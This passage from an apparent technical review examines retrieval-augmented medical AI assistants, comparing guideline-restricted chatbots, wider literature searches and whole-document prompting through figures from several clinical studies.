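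### What a wider search brings back

A wider search can fill such gaps only if it finds the right text. Wang and Chen (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering*, measured how much this matters. They had a model turn abstracts of Cochrane reviews, which pool the available studies on a medical question, into questions with the answer "yes", "no" or "no evidence". GPT-5 answered 67.8% correctly from memory. Wang and Chen then repeated 500 of the questions it had missed, with different text in the prompt.

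GPT-5 got 79% of these failed questions right when given the abstract behind the question. It got 23% right with the three most relevant abstracts from PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers, and 10% with random abstracts. The 10% is a better baseline than zero, because a model retrying a question with three possible answers will sometimes switch to the right one. Above that baseline, the related abstracts led to correct answers on about 13 in every 100 failed questions, and the source abstract on about 69.

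Wang and Chen had removed the right abstract from the PubMed results, so its absence was not a search failure. Their 23% figure shows how an assistant performs with related papers when it lacks the one that answers the question. OpenEvidence was in a similar position with the gynecologic cases, since it had many of the studies that NCCN's experts had presumably read but not the recommendations they drew from them.

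Wang and Chen also estimate accuracy over all the questions, at 93.2% with the right abstract and 75.2% with PubMed results. The second figure is 67.8% plus 23% of the remaining 32.2%. This assumes that extra text never turns a right answer into a wrong one, so 75.2% is an optimistic estimate. (Their figure for random abstracts, 65.1%, is lower than the score from memory, which this calculation can't produce, so it must have another origin.)

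In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) report that extra text turns right answers into wrong ones. They ran a typical medical RAG system over a mixed medical collection, using 100 questions from patients and 100 in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Expert answers to these questions yielded a total of 1,924 facts that adequate responses had to contain. Medical experts then checked whether the top 16 passages retrieved for each question contained the facts needed to answer it.

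| | Patient questions | Exam-style questions | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages that were relevant | 28.1% | 15.5% | 21.8% |
| Questions with no relevant passage | 25% | 37% | 31% |
| Needed facts that the passages contained | 53.6% | 27.8% | 40.7% |

These figures are much worse than the NICE system's, but the NICE test was much easier. Each NICE question came from a single passage, while Kim and colleagues' questions needed nearly ten facts each on average. A vignette about a feverish child may also share few words with the passage that identifies the disease. The audit shows that little of what a broad medical search returns may be useful, but it doesn't compare one publisher's documents with many, so it can't show how much of the problem comes from using many sources.

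The models then used the retrieved passages poorly. Only 41% of the passages GPT-4o cited were relevant, and it left about half of the relevant ones uncited. The experts judged 68% of its answers factual without retrieval and 62% with it. In one case, the search returned passages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy for a question about whether the plant's rash is contagious, and the smaller Llama-3.1-8B used them in its answer. In another, GPT-4o called 400 mg the safest single dose of ibuprofen and cited a study that had used that dose without examining its safety.

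Retrieval also led the models to omit some needed facts. When the passages lacked a needed fact, Llama included it in 39% of cases, compared with 47% for the same facts when it had no passages. For GPT-4o, the figure fell from 58% to 56%. Models given documents seem to omit some of what they would otherwise supply from memory, whether or not the documents cover the question.

Kim and colleagues improved the system in two ways. They had the model reason about the case first and use that reasoning to write a better search query, and they trained a filter on the experts' judgements to remove irrelevant passages. With both changes, Llama's accuracy on published diagnostic cases from the journal *JAMA* was 5 points higher than without retrieval. GPT-5.4, the strongest model they tested, scored 5 points lower on the same cases with ordinary retrieval than without retrieval, and 1 point lower with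 the improved system.

This seems to conflict with the gynecologic study, where GPT-5 gained a good deal from the NCCN guidelines. Kim and colleagues suggest a possible explanation, which is that benchmarks and published cases mostly test established knowledge that strong models have already learned, while retrieval should help more with specialised or recently changed material. Consistent with this, Wang and Chen found that GPT-5 correctly answered 79% of questions from memory when they came from the most cited Cochrane reviews, but only 59% when they came from the least cited. A wider search is probably most useful for obscure evidence, which is also the hardest to find.

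### OpenEvidence adds the guidelines

OpenEvidence and NCCN agreed in November 2025 to combine NCCN's cancer guidelines with the wider literature. The licence covers the guidelines and related material from NCCN's journal, and NCCN's content must pass its own quality review and link to the original documents, according to The ASCO Post's *NCCN Guidelines to Be Integrated Into OpenEvidence's Medical AI Platform*.

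The NCCN guidelines went live on OpenEvidence in April 2026. OpenEvidence said at the launch that when a doctor asks about a cancer case, its assistant finds the most relevant NCCN flowchart and shows it with peer-reviewed studies, citations and a link to NCCN's website. The company says that NCCN's quality review ensures fidelity to the guidelines. NCCN can review the content and a sample of answers, but it can't review every answer. The assistant may also misread the stage of a cancer and accurately reproduce a flowchart that doesn't apply. The link to NCCN's website helps with this if the doctor follows it.

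Dukes and colleagues treat the integration as outside confirmation that guidelines matter. It shows that OpenEvidence expected oncologists to want them, but the company had signed the agreement months before the study appeared, and a licensing decision is weak evidence about accuracy. Testing the current OpenEvidence on the same 50 cases would be more informative, especially if the company could also run them with the NCCN content switched off. That would change the source while keeping the model the same, which the original comparison did not do.

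In May 2026 OpenEvidence announced that ASCO's guidelines would also appear in its answers, and in September it added OncoKB, MSK's database of cancer mutations and treatments (Fierce Healthcare, *OpenEvidence, Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center partner to bring precision oncology AI*). The company says that 650,000 doctors, nearly two-thirds of all physicians, use the product (AJMC, 2026), so how it presents these sources matters to a large share of American medicine.

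When a product uses several authorities, they will sometimes disagree. In its NCCN announcement, OpenEvidence says that its systems place the guidance within the broader body of clinical evidence, but it does not say whether a summary should follow the guideline or a new trial when the two conflict.

### Two rheumatology societies in one database

Madrid, Benavent and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Clinical Application of Rheumatology Guidelines Using Large Language Models*, combined guidelines from two authorities of the same kind, the European Alliance of Associations for Rheumatology (EULAR) and the American College of Rheumatology (ACR). Rheumatologists selected 74 guidelines, and the team put them into one searchable database. ChatGPT 4.5 wrote ten questions from each guideline, according to the study's preprint. OpenAI's o3-mini answered all 740 with and without the database.

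Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, rated the answers with retrieval better in 92.8% of comparisons. Two rheumatologists, who didn't know which system wrote each answer, judged a random 15% of the questions and preferred the answers with retrieval in 71% and 75% of comparisons. The gap between the model's ratings and the rheumatologists' is a reason to discount scores that come only from a model judge.

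The abstract describes no step for handling disagreement between EULAR and ACR, and the test was unlikely to reveal one because each question came from a single guideline. A system could do well by finding that guideline and ignoring the other society's. In a plain RAG system with one shared database, EULAR's passages may fill the prompt if their wording is closer to the question, and the user may never learn that ACR advises something else. If passages from both reach the prompt, the model has to choose between them or report the conflict, and Schuster and colleagues found that models given conflicting statements usually choose one.

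Such conflicts are fairly common in some fields. *Inconsistent medication recommendations for immune-mediated inflammatory diseases* compares guidelines' advice on individual drugs before and during pregnancy and while breastfeeding. For pregnancy, gastroenterology guidelines gave consistent advice in 92.1% of comparisons, dermatology guidelines in 78.0% and rheumatology guidelines in only 68.9%. Guidelines probably agree more often on other topics, because there is little trial evidence on drug safety in pregnancy. But a pregnant patient's doctor would surely want to know that rheumatology guidelines differed in nearly a third of comparisons.

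### Fallback, side-by-side display and selection

The developer of a system with several sources has to decide which of them the system should answer from. Three designs are common, and a product can combine them.

In a **fallback** system, the assistant searches the preferred authority first and answers from it if it finds a suitable passage. Otherwise it searches a wider collection, and it should tell the user that the answer doesn't come from the authority. Chen and colleagues' ophthalmology assistant used a cruder version, which fell back on the model's memory instead of a wider collection.

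It is hard to decide when to fall back on the wider search, because a failed search doesn't show whether the guideline lacks the answer or the search missed the right paragraph. In the earlier example of 1,000 questions, the search failed for 325. Of those, 75, or nearly a quarter, would go to the wider search even though the guideline contained the answer.

The opposite error is to answer from a passage that is related to the subject but not relevant to the question. To avoid this, software has to filter passages by relevance, and it does so imperfectly. Measured against the experts' judgments, Kim and colleagues' filter had an F1 score of 0.62, where 1 is perfect. F1 combines the share of kept passages that are relevant with the share of relevant passages that are kept.

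Even so, falling back to the open web is worthwhile when the authoritative source is clearly more accurate than the web on the questions it covers. Suppose the assistant in the example passes the 292 questions on which it abstained to a web search, which answers 98% of them with its usual accuracy of 82%. The combined system gives about 883 right answers and 111 wrong ones, compared with 804 and 176 for the web alone. But questions that a guideline leaves out are probably harder than average. If the web search gets only 60% of these right, and its overall accuracy stays at 82%, the combined totals are about 820 and 174, hardly better than the web alone. In that case, the web search must be about as accurate as the guideline system on the other questions, so consulting the guideline first adds little.

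In a **side-by-side display**, the assistant searches each source separately, so that one publisher's passages can't crowd out another's. It then shows each recommendation with its publisher and date, notes whether they agree, and leaves the choice to the reader. OpenEvidence partly does this by showing an NCCN flowchart with published studies, but it pairs the guideline with evidence, not with another publisher's guideline.

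The hard part is matching recommendations that address the same question. Two societies may seem to disagree because one is writing about newly diagnosed patients and the other about patients whose first drug has failed. *A comparative review of inflammatory bowel disease guidelines* describes how the Japanese gastroenterology society covers the main areas of care in one integrated guideline, while its European counterpart spreads its advice over separate documents, none of which necessarily gives its full position. An assistant that retrieves one document from each society could therefore show a disagreement that the remaining documents would resolve.

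The model also shouldn't rely on memory to detect conflicts. Wang and Chen asked GPT-5, without showing it the abstracts, whether each Cochrane review had reported a discrepancy between randomised trials and observational studies. Its F1 score for identifying the reviews that reported one was 0.13. Showing both texts at least lets a specialist see the conflict, but it is less helpful to a patient or a doctor outside the specialty, who may have no basis for choosing between two expert bodies.

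**Selection.** A selector decides which sources to permit before the search begins, as Masanneck and colleagues proposed for neurology. It can base this choice on the question or on facts about the user. An AI research assistant from the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute matches its recommendations to the therapies approved in a region, according to GeneOnline. A rule based on region is fairly safe because the operator usually knows where a hospital is, but inferring the right specialty from a question is harder.

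A selector's mistakes are serious because the search can't find a passage in a source that was left out. Suppose a narrower search raises the chance of finding the right passage from 80% to 90% when the right source is included. The selector then has to include that source for at least 89% of questions (0.80 divided by 0.90) to match the wider search. Questions that cross specialties will cause many of the failures. If a pregnant patient has both arthritis and bowel disease, a selector that includes only rheumatology guidelines will exclude the gastroenterologists' advice on the same drugs.

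Kim and colleagues found some direct evidence that narrowing the sources can reduce accuracy. When they ran their improved system on two Llama models with different collections, only the combined collection helped with every type of question. Medical references alone and Wikipedia alone each reduced accuracy on the *JAMA* cases. A selector can guard against this by allowing several sources when the best choice is uncertain, but the model then receives more irrelevant passages.

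## Ten German rheumatology chatbots, each limited to one guideline

Most of the tests described so far used questions that researchers had written or selected, often from the source the assistant was searching. German rheumatologists instead gave single-source chatbots to patients and recorded what they asked. Rheumatic diseases such as rheumatoid arthritis last for life, and patients keep having questions about side effects, exercise or pregnancy between short appointments. *Development and Nationwide Multicentre Evaluation of Guideline-Grounded Large Language Model Chatbots* (Wilhelmi, Bartsch and colleagues, 2026) describes ten chatbots, each for a different rheumatic disease and able to search only the latest valid German guideline for it.

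The chatbots were online from 2 September 2025 to 31 January 2026. Rheumatologists at 13 centres handed out leaflets with QR codes, and patient organisations shared the links. The chatbots answered 6,291 questions in 1,534 sessions. The rheumatoid arthritis chatbot was used most, followed by the one for axial spondyloarthritis, an inflammatory disease of the spine.

### A restriction made of settings and instructions

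All ten chatbots ran on a November 2024 version of GPT-4o. The software split each guideline into passages along its section structure and searched them by keyword and by meaning. It ranked the results by a score weighted 70% on similarity of meaning and 30% on shared words, discarded passages below 20% similarity and put up to eight in the prompt. When a patient asked a follow-up question, the software first rewrote it as a complete question so that the search did not depend on the earlier conversation.

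The team used a prompt instructing the model to write in plain language and keep strictly to the guideline. They also set a low temperature, which reduces randomness in the model's choice of words. These measures do not prevent the model from answering from its training. A low temperature makes it choose its most probable words more often, but those may come from training as easily as from the guideline. The similarity threshold removes unrelated passages, but a passage on the right topic can pass it without containing the answer.

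The citations don't prevent it either, because the software added them after the model had written its answer, by matching sentences to the retrieved passages. A sentence the model wrote from memory can get a guideline reference if the guideline contains something similar.

### Few abstentions, unknown coverage

The chatbots abstained in 263 exchanges, or 4.2% of the total. Rheumatologists reviewed these and found that the guideline contained the answer in 45 of them (17.1%), but the system had missed or failed to use it. The other 218 abstentions, 3.5% of all exchanges, were due to gaps in the guidelines.

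Wilhelmi and colleagues report that when the guideline lacked an answer, the model sometimes gave a clinically appropriate one from its general training, against its instructions. Counting abstentions therefore misses some of the gaps in the guidelines, so it doesn't follow that the guidelines covered more than 96% of what patients asked.

The 218 justified abstentions are compatible with very different levels of coverage, depending on how often the chatbots abstained when they should have:

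| Share of uncovered questions on which the chatbots abstained | Coverage implied |
|---|---|
| 100% | 96.5% |
| 50% | 93.1% |
| 25% | 86.1% |
| 10% | 65.3% |

Earlier results don't narrow this down much, since the rates ranged from 3% for a small model to 87% for the Icelandic service. A rheumatologist could measure coverage directly with fairly little work, by taking 200 random questions and checking whether the guideline answers each one, regardless of what the chatbot did. If coverage were around 85%, this sample would estimate it to within about 5 percentage points.

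The rheumatologist would also need a category for partial coverage. One patient asked whether strength training or endurance exercise is better for the back. *Axiale Spondyloarthritis inklusive Morbus Bechterew und Frühformen* (Kiltz, Braun and colleagues, 2019), the short version of a German guideline on axial spondyloarthritis, recommends regular exercise, with supervised sessions in addition to exercises at home, but its recommendations don't compare strength with endurance training. A faithful chatbot would report the advice on exercise and add that the guideline doesn't settle the comparison. A model trained on thousands of articles on back pain can easily compare the two, and most patients would probably prefer that.

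A chatbot can answer other questions only with more information. Another patient had been taking medication for a week and a half and asked when it would start working. For axial spondyloarthritis, the same guideline recommends judging anti-inflammatory painkillers after two to four weeks and biologic drugs after twelve weeks, so the chatbot would first have to ask which drug the patient was taking.

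### Why an instruction is not enough

In *Development of retrieval-augmented generation–based large language model for drug-induced liver injury*, Rao, Cholankeril and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of telling a model to use one source from the effect of giving it text from that source. They put 25 questions to three versions of GPT-4o. The first received passages from LiverTox, a US government database on drugs that damage the liver. The second received no passages but was instructed to refer only to LiverTox, and the third had neither. Three liver specialists scored the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing which version had written them.

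The version with passages scored 4.58 for accuracy, the version with only the instruction scored 3.24, and the version with neither scored 3.64. The difference between the last two could be due to chance. The instruction did change how the answers looked. When asked about the antidepressant duloxetine, the instruction-only version began "According to the LiverTox database" and then gave the drug a likelihood score of C for causing liver injury, but LiverTox's score is B. This is arguably worse than an ordinary error from memory, because the citation gives the reader a reason to trust it.

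Rao and colleagues also gave the passages to three other models and found no hallucinations in the 100 answers written with them. The German chatbots had both passages and an instruction but still sometimes answered from memory, probably because patients asked whatever they wanted to know. Rao and colleagues chose their questions partly to test retrieval from LiverTox, and the search found relevant entries for all 25, so the models had little missing information to fill in.

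GPT-4o is now an old model, and a newer one might fill gaps in the guideline from its training data more or less often. Changing the model could therefore raise or lower the abstention rate even if the guideline stayed the same.

### Correct answers that the guideline did not support

There were too many answers (6,291) to read closely, so Wilhelmi and colleagues had another language model, gpt-oss:120b, rate them on three-point scales. Two rheumatologists independently rated 100 random answers for comparison, though only one of them rated guideline adherence. The last column of the table gives gpt-oss:120b's agreement with each rheumatologist, corrected for chance, where 1 is perfect.

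| Measure | Answers with the top rating | Agreement with rheumatologists (AC2) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 95.3% | 0.91 and 0.96 |
| Correctness | 79.1% | 0.82 and 0.74 |
| Completeness | 63.7% | 0.81 and 0.68 |
| Guideline adherence | 45.0% | 0.38 |

The judge rated a further 14.9% of answers partially correct, meaning they had minor or outdated inaccuracies, and 6.0% incorrect. It rated 44.2% of answers partially adherent to the guideline and 10.9% not adherent.

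To assess adherence, the judge checked whether the passages retrieved for each exchange supported the answer. This is closer to fidelity to those passages than to agreement with the whole guideline. If the search missed a recommendation and the model gave the same advice from memory, the answer could count as non-adherent even though it matched the guideline.

Even so, 79.1% of the answers were rated fully correct and only 45.0% fully supported by the retrieved text, so at least 34% were correct without being fully supported. That is more than 2,100 answers, about eight times the number of abstentions. If the ratings are roughly right, a good deal of what patients read came from GPT-4o's training and not from the guideline passages. Most of it may have been good advice, but patients who believed that a rheumatology society had endorsed every sentence were mistaken.

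The ratings could be very inaccurate, though. An agreement of 0.38 is weak, and Wilhelmi and colleagues advise caution with the adherence figures. Language models used as judges tend to avoid the ends of a scale. When rating whether answers were ready to give to patients, this judge gave the top rating to 21.9%, while the two rheumatologists gave it to 93% and 86% of their sample. If the judge was equally strict about adherence, many of the "partially adherent" answers were fully supported.

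That problem affects the 684 answers rated non-adherent less, and they can be used to make a rough estimate of coverage. If all 684 were responses to questions the guideline didn't cover, the guideline covered between 86% and 89% of the questions, depending on whether the judge also counted abstentions as non-adherent. Some of the 684 probably resulted from search failures or misreadings instead, which would raise the estimate. Answers from memory that the judge rated partially adherent would lower it.

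The safety figure needs some care too. The rating scale defined an incorrect answer as one with major errors and potential for harm, and the judge rated 6.0% of answers incorrect. Yet only 4.7% of answers fell below the top safety rating, so the judge must have rated at least 75 answers both potentially harmful and completely safe.

The judge flagged 11 answers as potentially unsafe, and the two rheumatologists agreed on only one of them, which stated that patients could take cortisone by injection under the skin during a flare. Any unsafe answers that the judge missed would be more worrying. A random sample of 100 answers would contain few dangerous ones, so the good agreement on safety between the judge and the doctors mostly reflects harmless answers. Wilhelmi and colleagues call for a separate test on a sample with many more unsafe answers.

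### The JAK inhibitor error

One chatbot gave a wrong answer even though it seems to have followed its instructions. The question concerned ankylosing spondylitis, the form of axial spondyloarthritis in which damage is visible on X-rays. The chatbot answered that "at present" no Janus kinase (JAK) inhibitor, a tablet that blocks inflammatory signals inside cells, was specifically approved for the disease.

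The European Commission approved one of them, upadacitinib, for ankylosing spondylitis in January 2021 (Healio, *European Commission approves upadacitinib for PsA, ankylosing spondylitis*, 2021), more than four and a half years before the chatbots went online. The G-BA (2023), the committee that decides what Germany's public health insurers cover, listed upadacitinib among drugs for axial spondyloarthritis. A 2025 medbee training text for Austrian doctors adds a second approved JAK inhibitor, tofacitinib. At least one of the chatbots' users knew this and left a comment giving both drugs' brand names.

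Wilhelmi and colleagues trace the error to the guideline, which did not reflect recent approvals. The 2019 edition by Kiltz and colleagues fits that description, since it makes recommendations on two classes of biologic drug but none on JAK inhibitors. It was last revised in November 2018, and its next review was planned for November 2023. The German guideline register has since marked it as more than five years without an update and under revision. If the chatbot used this edition, the review was almost two years overdue when the study began.

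In the simple model of a restricted assistant, validity failed while coverage, retrieval and fidelity held. Better abstention would not have helped, because the source appeared to contain an answer, and neither would a stricter restriction. Rao and colleagues give October 2023 as the estimated end of GPT-4o's training data, well after the European approval, so the model may have learned the right answer in training but not used it. Answers from memory, which weakened the restriction elsewhere, could have corrected this error.

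The error came largely from the words "at present". The statement about approvals was true when the guideline was written but false by the time the chatbot repeated it in the present tense. If the chatbot had written that the 2019 guideline listed no approved JAK inhibitor, the answer would have been both faithful to the guideline and correct, and the date would have given the patient a reason to ask a doctor. Developers could require a date on any statement about approvals, though this would warn the reader without supplying the missing fact.

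The missing fact matters to a patient whose biologic drugs have stopped working. It also shows how much the advice of two authorities on one disease can diverge. In June 2026 the American College of Rheumatology and two partner organisations upgraded their recommendation of JAK inhibitors for axial spondyloarthritis to strong, according to Rheum Live's *ACR Updates AxSpA Guidelines, Adds Juvenile recommendations* (2026).

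### What patients found missing

Patients gave a "like" to 92.9% of the 2,671 answers they rated. Of the 602 patients who completed a questionnaire, 80.2% considered the chatbot a useful addition to existing patient materials and 56.0% preferred it to a general internet search, but only 67.3% found its answers trustworthy. Patients who tried a chatbot and completed the questionnaire were probably keener on the idea than the average patient. A "like" is also weak evidence that an answer is correct, since few patients would recognise an outdated statement about drug approvals.

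The complaints are more useful to a developer. Of the 190 dislikes, 125 were for insufficient detail. One patient wanted to know which omega-3 fatty acids to take, at what dose, and what to eat besides fish. Others asked for links to further reputable information, fuller details of the sources, or more connections between topics.

Wilhelmi and colleagues conclude that guidelines alone may be too narrow and that developers should consider adding other verified material, including information written for patients. They note that a chatbot kept strictly to one guideline leaves relevant questions unanswered and loses patients' trust, but that nobody can tell where an answer came from when the model goes beyond the guideline on its own. Adding vetted documents would let the chatbot answer more questions while still showing its source.

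The complaints support this only in part. A guideline written for doctors may well lack advice on omega-3 doses, and a good patient leaflet could fill that gap. But the prompt specified simple language without technical terms, which may be why some answers lacked detail. Comparing the chatbots' answers with the full guideline text would show how much available detail they left out.

The JAK error is a better reason to add a second source, in this case a regulator's list of approved drugs. Regulators decide which drugs to approve, so their list is a more suitable authority on approvals than any guideline. However, the list would directly conflict with an outdated guideline, and the model would have to choose between them unless the developer specified in advance that the list prevails on approvals and the guideline on when to use a drug.

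### LiVersa's thirty documents

LiVersa, an earlier prototype from the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), had the same trouble with missing documents. It answered doctors' questions from 30 documents published by the American Association for the Study of Liver Diseases (AASLD). *Development of a Liver Disease-Specific Large Language Model Chat Interface* (Ge, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes a first test on ten short cases about hepatitis B and screening for liver cancer. LiVersa answered all ten yes-or-no questions correctly, but its reasoning was partly wrong in three.

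One of the three was a 25-year-old Haitian man with hepatitis B. LiVersa correctly recommended screening for liver cancer because he came from a country where hepatitis B is common. The answer key's reasoning came from AASLD's 2018 guidance, which recommended early screening for patients of African descent, but LiVersa had only the 2023 edition.

Here the source was newer than the answer key, the reverse of the JAK error. Ge and colleagues attribute the faulty reasoning to the missing 2018 document and suggest adding more literature, including other societies' guidelines. Those guidelines might help, but adding a superseded edition to match an old test would be a poor remedy, because the assistant could then retrieve advice that its publisher had replaced. Ge and colleagues also note that the key assumed a man from Haiti is of African descent, which no extra document would correct, and that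 a better answer would have asked about his background.

For the version published in *Hepatology* in 2024, Ge and colleagues had 15 liver specialists compare how LiVersa, ChatGPT 4 and Meta's Llama 2 answered ten questions. The specialists rated LiVersa more accurate than ChatGPT 4 but less comprehensive and less safe. An accurate answer can be unsafe because it leaves out a warning, as most of the unsafe answers did in the test of the NICE system. Ge and colleagues blame LiVersa's limited number of documents. In *Application of artificial intelligence in hepatology*, a review of such systems, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) call for checks on the sources' coverage and versions.

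Ten questions are too few to conclude much from, and all three models are long out of date. Despite its mixed reviews, LiVersa was available to selected liver specialists at UCSF by 2025, according to UCSF's *LiVersa-CirrhosisRx* (2025). In preliminary results from an evaluation built around 54 past cases, 71% of LiVersa's drafts of written advice to other doctors were helpful and 4% had potential for harm. A doctor has to confirm any action based on the tool's advice, a safeguard the German patients did not have.

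### One large collection or several small ones

Adding documents to a chatbot's collection may make the right passage harder to find. O'Dell and DeOrio (2025) tested this in *Specialist vs. Generalist Generative AI for Student Learning*, using a University of Michigan programming course with five projects. They built five chatbots on GPT-4 that could each search the materials for one project, and a sixth that could search the materials for all five. The materials included project specifications, lectures and more than 2,500 threads from the course forum. Instructors then graded the chatbots' answers to 340 real student questions, with answers from ChatGPT, which had no course materials, for comparison.

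| Chatbot | Correct | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| One project's materials | 77% | 70% |
| All five projects' materials | 80% | 70% |
| ChatGPT without materials | 70% | 26% |

Having the course materials made answers much more helpful, but narrowing the materials to one project had no detectable effect on helpfulness. With 340 questions, the 3-point difference in correctness has a margin of error of roughly 6 points, so a small advantage for either design is possible. Correctness alone is a poor measure, because some of ChatGPT's answers counted as correct for listing many possibilities, one of which was right, and a student would still not have known what to do.

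O'Dell and DeOrio think the larger collection did no harm because the projects had little in common. A question about building a search engine shares few words with the materials for a photo-sharing site, so the search seldom returned material from the wrong project. They suggest testing projects with more overlap, where a narrow collection might do better.

Rheumatology guidelines overlap much more than that. Cortisone, for instance, treats several of the ten diseases, at different doses and for different lengths of time. A single chatbot with all ten guidelines could retrieve a passage about the right drug for the wrong disease, and the answer would look well sourced. Separate chatbots avoid this if the patient picks the right one, but not everyone can. Among the patients who completed the German questionnaire, 42, or 7%, had no confirmed rheumatological diagnosis, and others may have had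 more than one disease. A combined system could ask for the diagnosis first, then search the matching guideline if there is one and all ten if there isn't.

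## Finding every relevant recommendation within a guideline

Even a chatbot with the right guideline can miss part of an answer, because many questions depend on several recommendations in different chapters. In the simple model of a restricted assistant, r was the chance that the search finds the one passage a question needs. If a question needs eight passages and the search independently finds each one 90% of the time, it finds all eight only 43% of the time.

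### Three recommendations, five or all of them

In *The Selection Bottleneck Versus Attention Diffusion*, Issaoui, Dawson and colleagues (2026) measured this kind of loss with Canada's living guideline on concussion in children. They put 52 clinical questions to GPT-5.2 in three runs. The prompt contained the whole guideline in one run, only the three recommendations that a search had ranked highest in another, and only the top five in the other. The model, its settings and its instructions stayed the same. Each answer had to end with the identifiers of the recommendations it cited.

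The identifiers make it possible to score an answer by the recommendations it cites. Recall is the share of the required recommendations that the answer cites, and precision is the share of the cited recommendations that are required. Suppose a complete answer needs recommendations A, B, C, D and E, and the assistant cites A, B and F. Its recall is 2/5, or 0.40, and its precision is 2/3, or 0.67, because F isn't required. Issaoui and colleagues averaged these scores over the 52 questions, giving each question equal weight however many recommendations it needed.

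| Text in the prompt | Recall | Precision | Median response time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole guideline | 1.000 | 1.000 | about 45 seconds |
| Top five recommendations | 0.473 | 0.789 | about 25 seconds |
| Top three recommendations | 0.360 | 1.000 | about 25 seconds |

None of the answers cited a recommendation that doesn't exist. A clinician who checked the citations in the top-three answers would have found that they were all real and relevant, but on average those answers left out almost two-thirds of the required recommendations.

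Much of that loss probably comes from the limit of three. If an answer needs n recommendations, three can supply at most 3/n of them. Issaoui and colleagues do not report how many each question needed, but their scores are consistent with an average of about eight. If every question needed 8.33 and the model cited everything it received, three correct citations would give a recall of 0.36. Five citations with a precision of 0.789 would include 3.9 correct ones, for a recall of 0.47. Both match the published figures. On those assumptions, even a perfect search returning five results could not have exceeded a recall of 0.60, so the results reflect the short lists more than the limits of retrieval in general.

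The search was also deliberately basic. It gave equal weight to shared words and similar meaning, and nobody tuned it for this guideline. A better search that returned 15 or 20 results might have closed much of the gap.

The perfect score for the whole guideline should also be interpreted with care, because the team reconstructed the answer key from an audit of an earlier version of their chatbot. In that audit, two clinicians who had helped develop the guideline reviewed the chatbot's answers. For each question, the team took the recommendations in the old answer, removed any that the reviewer had called inapplicable and added any that the reviewer had called missing. The key therefore lacks any relevant recommendation that both the old answer and the reviewer missed.

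GPT-5.2 then matched this key exactly on all 52 questions. Two specialists working separately would probably not agree that closely. The match would be less surprising if the audited chatbot had also read the whole guideline, because its answers would resemble GPT-5.2's. Each clinician reviewed different questions, so we can't tell from the audit how often the clinicians would have disagreed. Issaoui and colleagues describe the work as a pilot on one guideline and do not claim that whole-document prompting is generally free of errors.

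The extra 20 seconds could matter in an emergency department. But the method does not inherently take 25 or 45 seconds, because those times include the model's writing time and any network delay. Lewis and colleagues report that their NICE system answers in about 5 to 10 seconds with ten passages in the prompt.

### When a long document gets in the way

Sivakumar, Sugumaran and Qiang (2026) got the opposite result in *RAG-X*, using much smaller models. They asked three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters 59 questions about 11 guideline documents from the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and prevention. The models answered with no document, with the whole document and with the top three passages.

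| Correct answers | No document | Whole document | Top three passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35% | 54% | 71% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 33% | 61% | 69% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50% | 47% | 54% |

Qwen did no better with the whole document than with none. Issaoui and colleagues call this danger attention diffusion, where the model fails to use the relevant text in its prompt because the prompt contains so much other text.

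Two differences besides model size help reconcile the studies. The passages in *RAG-X* were up to 1,024 tokens long, so three of them could hold far more than three concussion recommendations, each of which is a short title and a paragraph. The scoring also penalized omissions less, because an answer counted as correct if it passed any one of four tests of similarity to the reference answer, and a partial answer can pass such a test. Long passages still waste some space. In the best configuration that Sivakumar and colleagues tested, 22% of the retrieved text was redundant, and each repeated passage takes the place of one that might have added information.

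The same trade-off appears outside medicine. *Credit Cards, Confusion, Computation, and Consequences* (2026) reports 75.5% accuracy on questions about credit card agreements with the full agreement in the prompt, and 72.9% with eight retrieved excerpts. In most of the failures the researchers read, the excerpts lacked a condition, an exception or a link to another section. The difference in accuracy is small, but conditions and exceptions are also the parts of a guideline that a doctor most needs.

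Larger models handle long text better, though probably not perfectly. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026) reports that all seven Gemini models tested did better with a condensed excerpt from a medical reference than with the full entry.

### Faithful answers with missing conditions

A single guideline may fit in a prompt, but a publisher's whole collection usually won't. NICE's 300 guidelines contain about 2.9 million words, while the models Lewis and colleagues tested could accept at most one million tokens. Their system therefore has to search for passages.

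The search scored well, with a mean reciprocal rank of 0.814 even before reranking. This measure gives a question 1 point if the right passage comes first, 1/2 if it comes second, 1/3 if it comes third and so on, then averages the points over all the questions.

After reranking, the right passage was in the top ten for 99.1% of questions, but each question had exactly one right passage, so the figure doesn't measure how often a search would find everything relevant. If a question needed eight passages and each independently had a 99.1% chance of being found, the chance of finding all eight would be 93%. Real results would probably be worse, because all eight would have to fit into the top ten and some might share little wording with the question. Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that real questions often draw on several sources at once and call for tests with such questions.

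The system's fidelity score of 99.5% comes from a smaller test of 70 questions the team curated by hand. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each claim in an answer followed from the retrieved passages, and the answer's score was the share of claims that did. The lowest score for any o4-mini answer was 0.857, equivalent to six supported claims out of seven, which Lewis and colleagues attribute to an error by the judge. Because of the indentation in a thyroid guideline, the judge misread an instruction for both adults and children as applying only to children. The true figure may therefore be slightly above 99.5%.

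The fidelity score counts only the claims an answer makes, so it is like precision and doesn't measure recall. In the earlier example of catheter treatment for a clot, the 14-day limit is only one of NICE's four conditions. Patients must also have good functional status, a life expectancy of at least a year and a low risk of bleeding. An answer that gives only the 14-day limit has perfect fidelity because the passage supports everything it says, even though it omits the other three conditions. In this case, the search found the right passage, but the model left those conditions out of its summary.

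The clinicians' ratings confirm that fidelity and completeness can come apart. Seven clinicians compared answers from two models that had the same retrieved passages:

| 70 answers from each model | o4-mini | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | 99.5% | 99.3% |
| Partial answers, average per clinician | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Unsafe answers, average per clinician | 3.0 | 1.0 |

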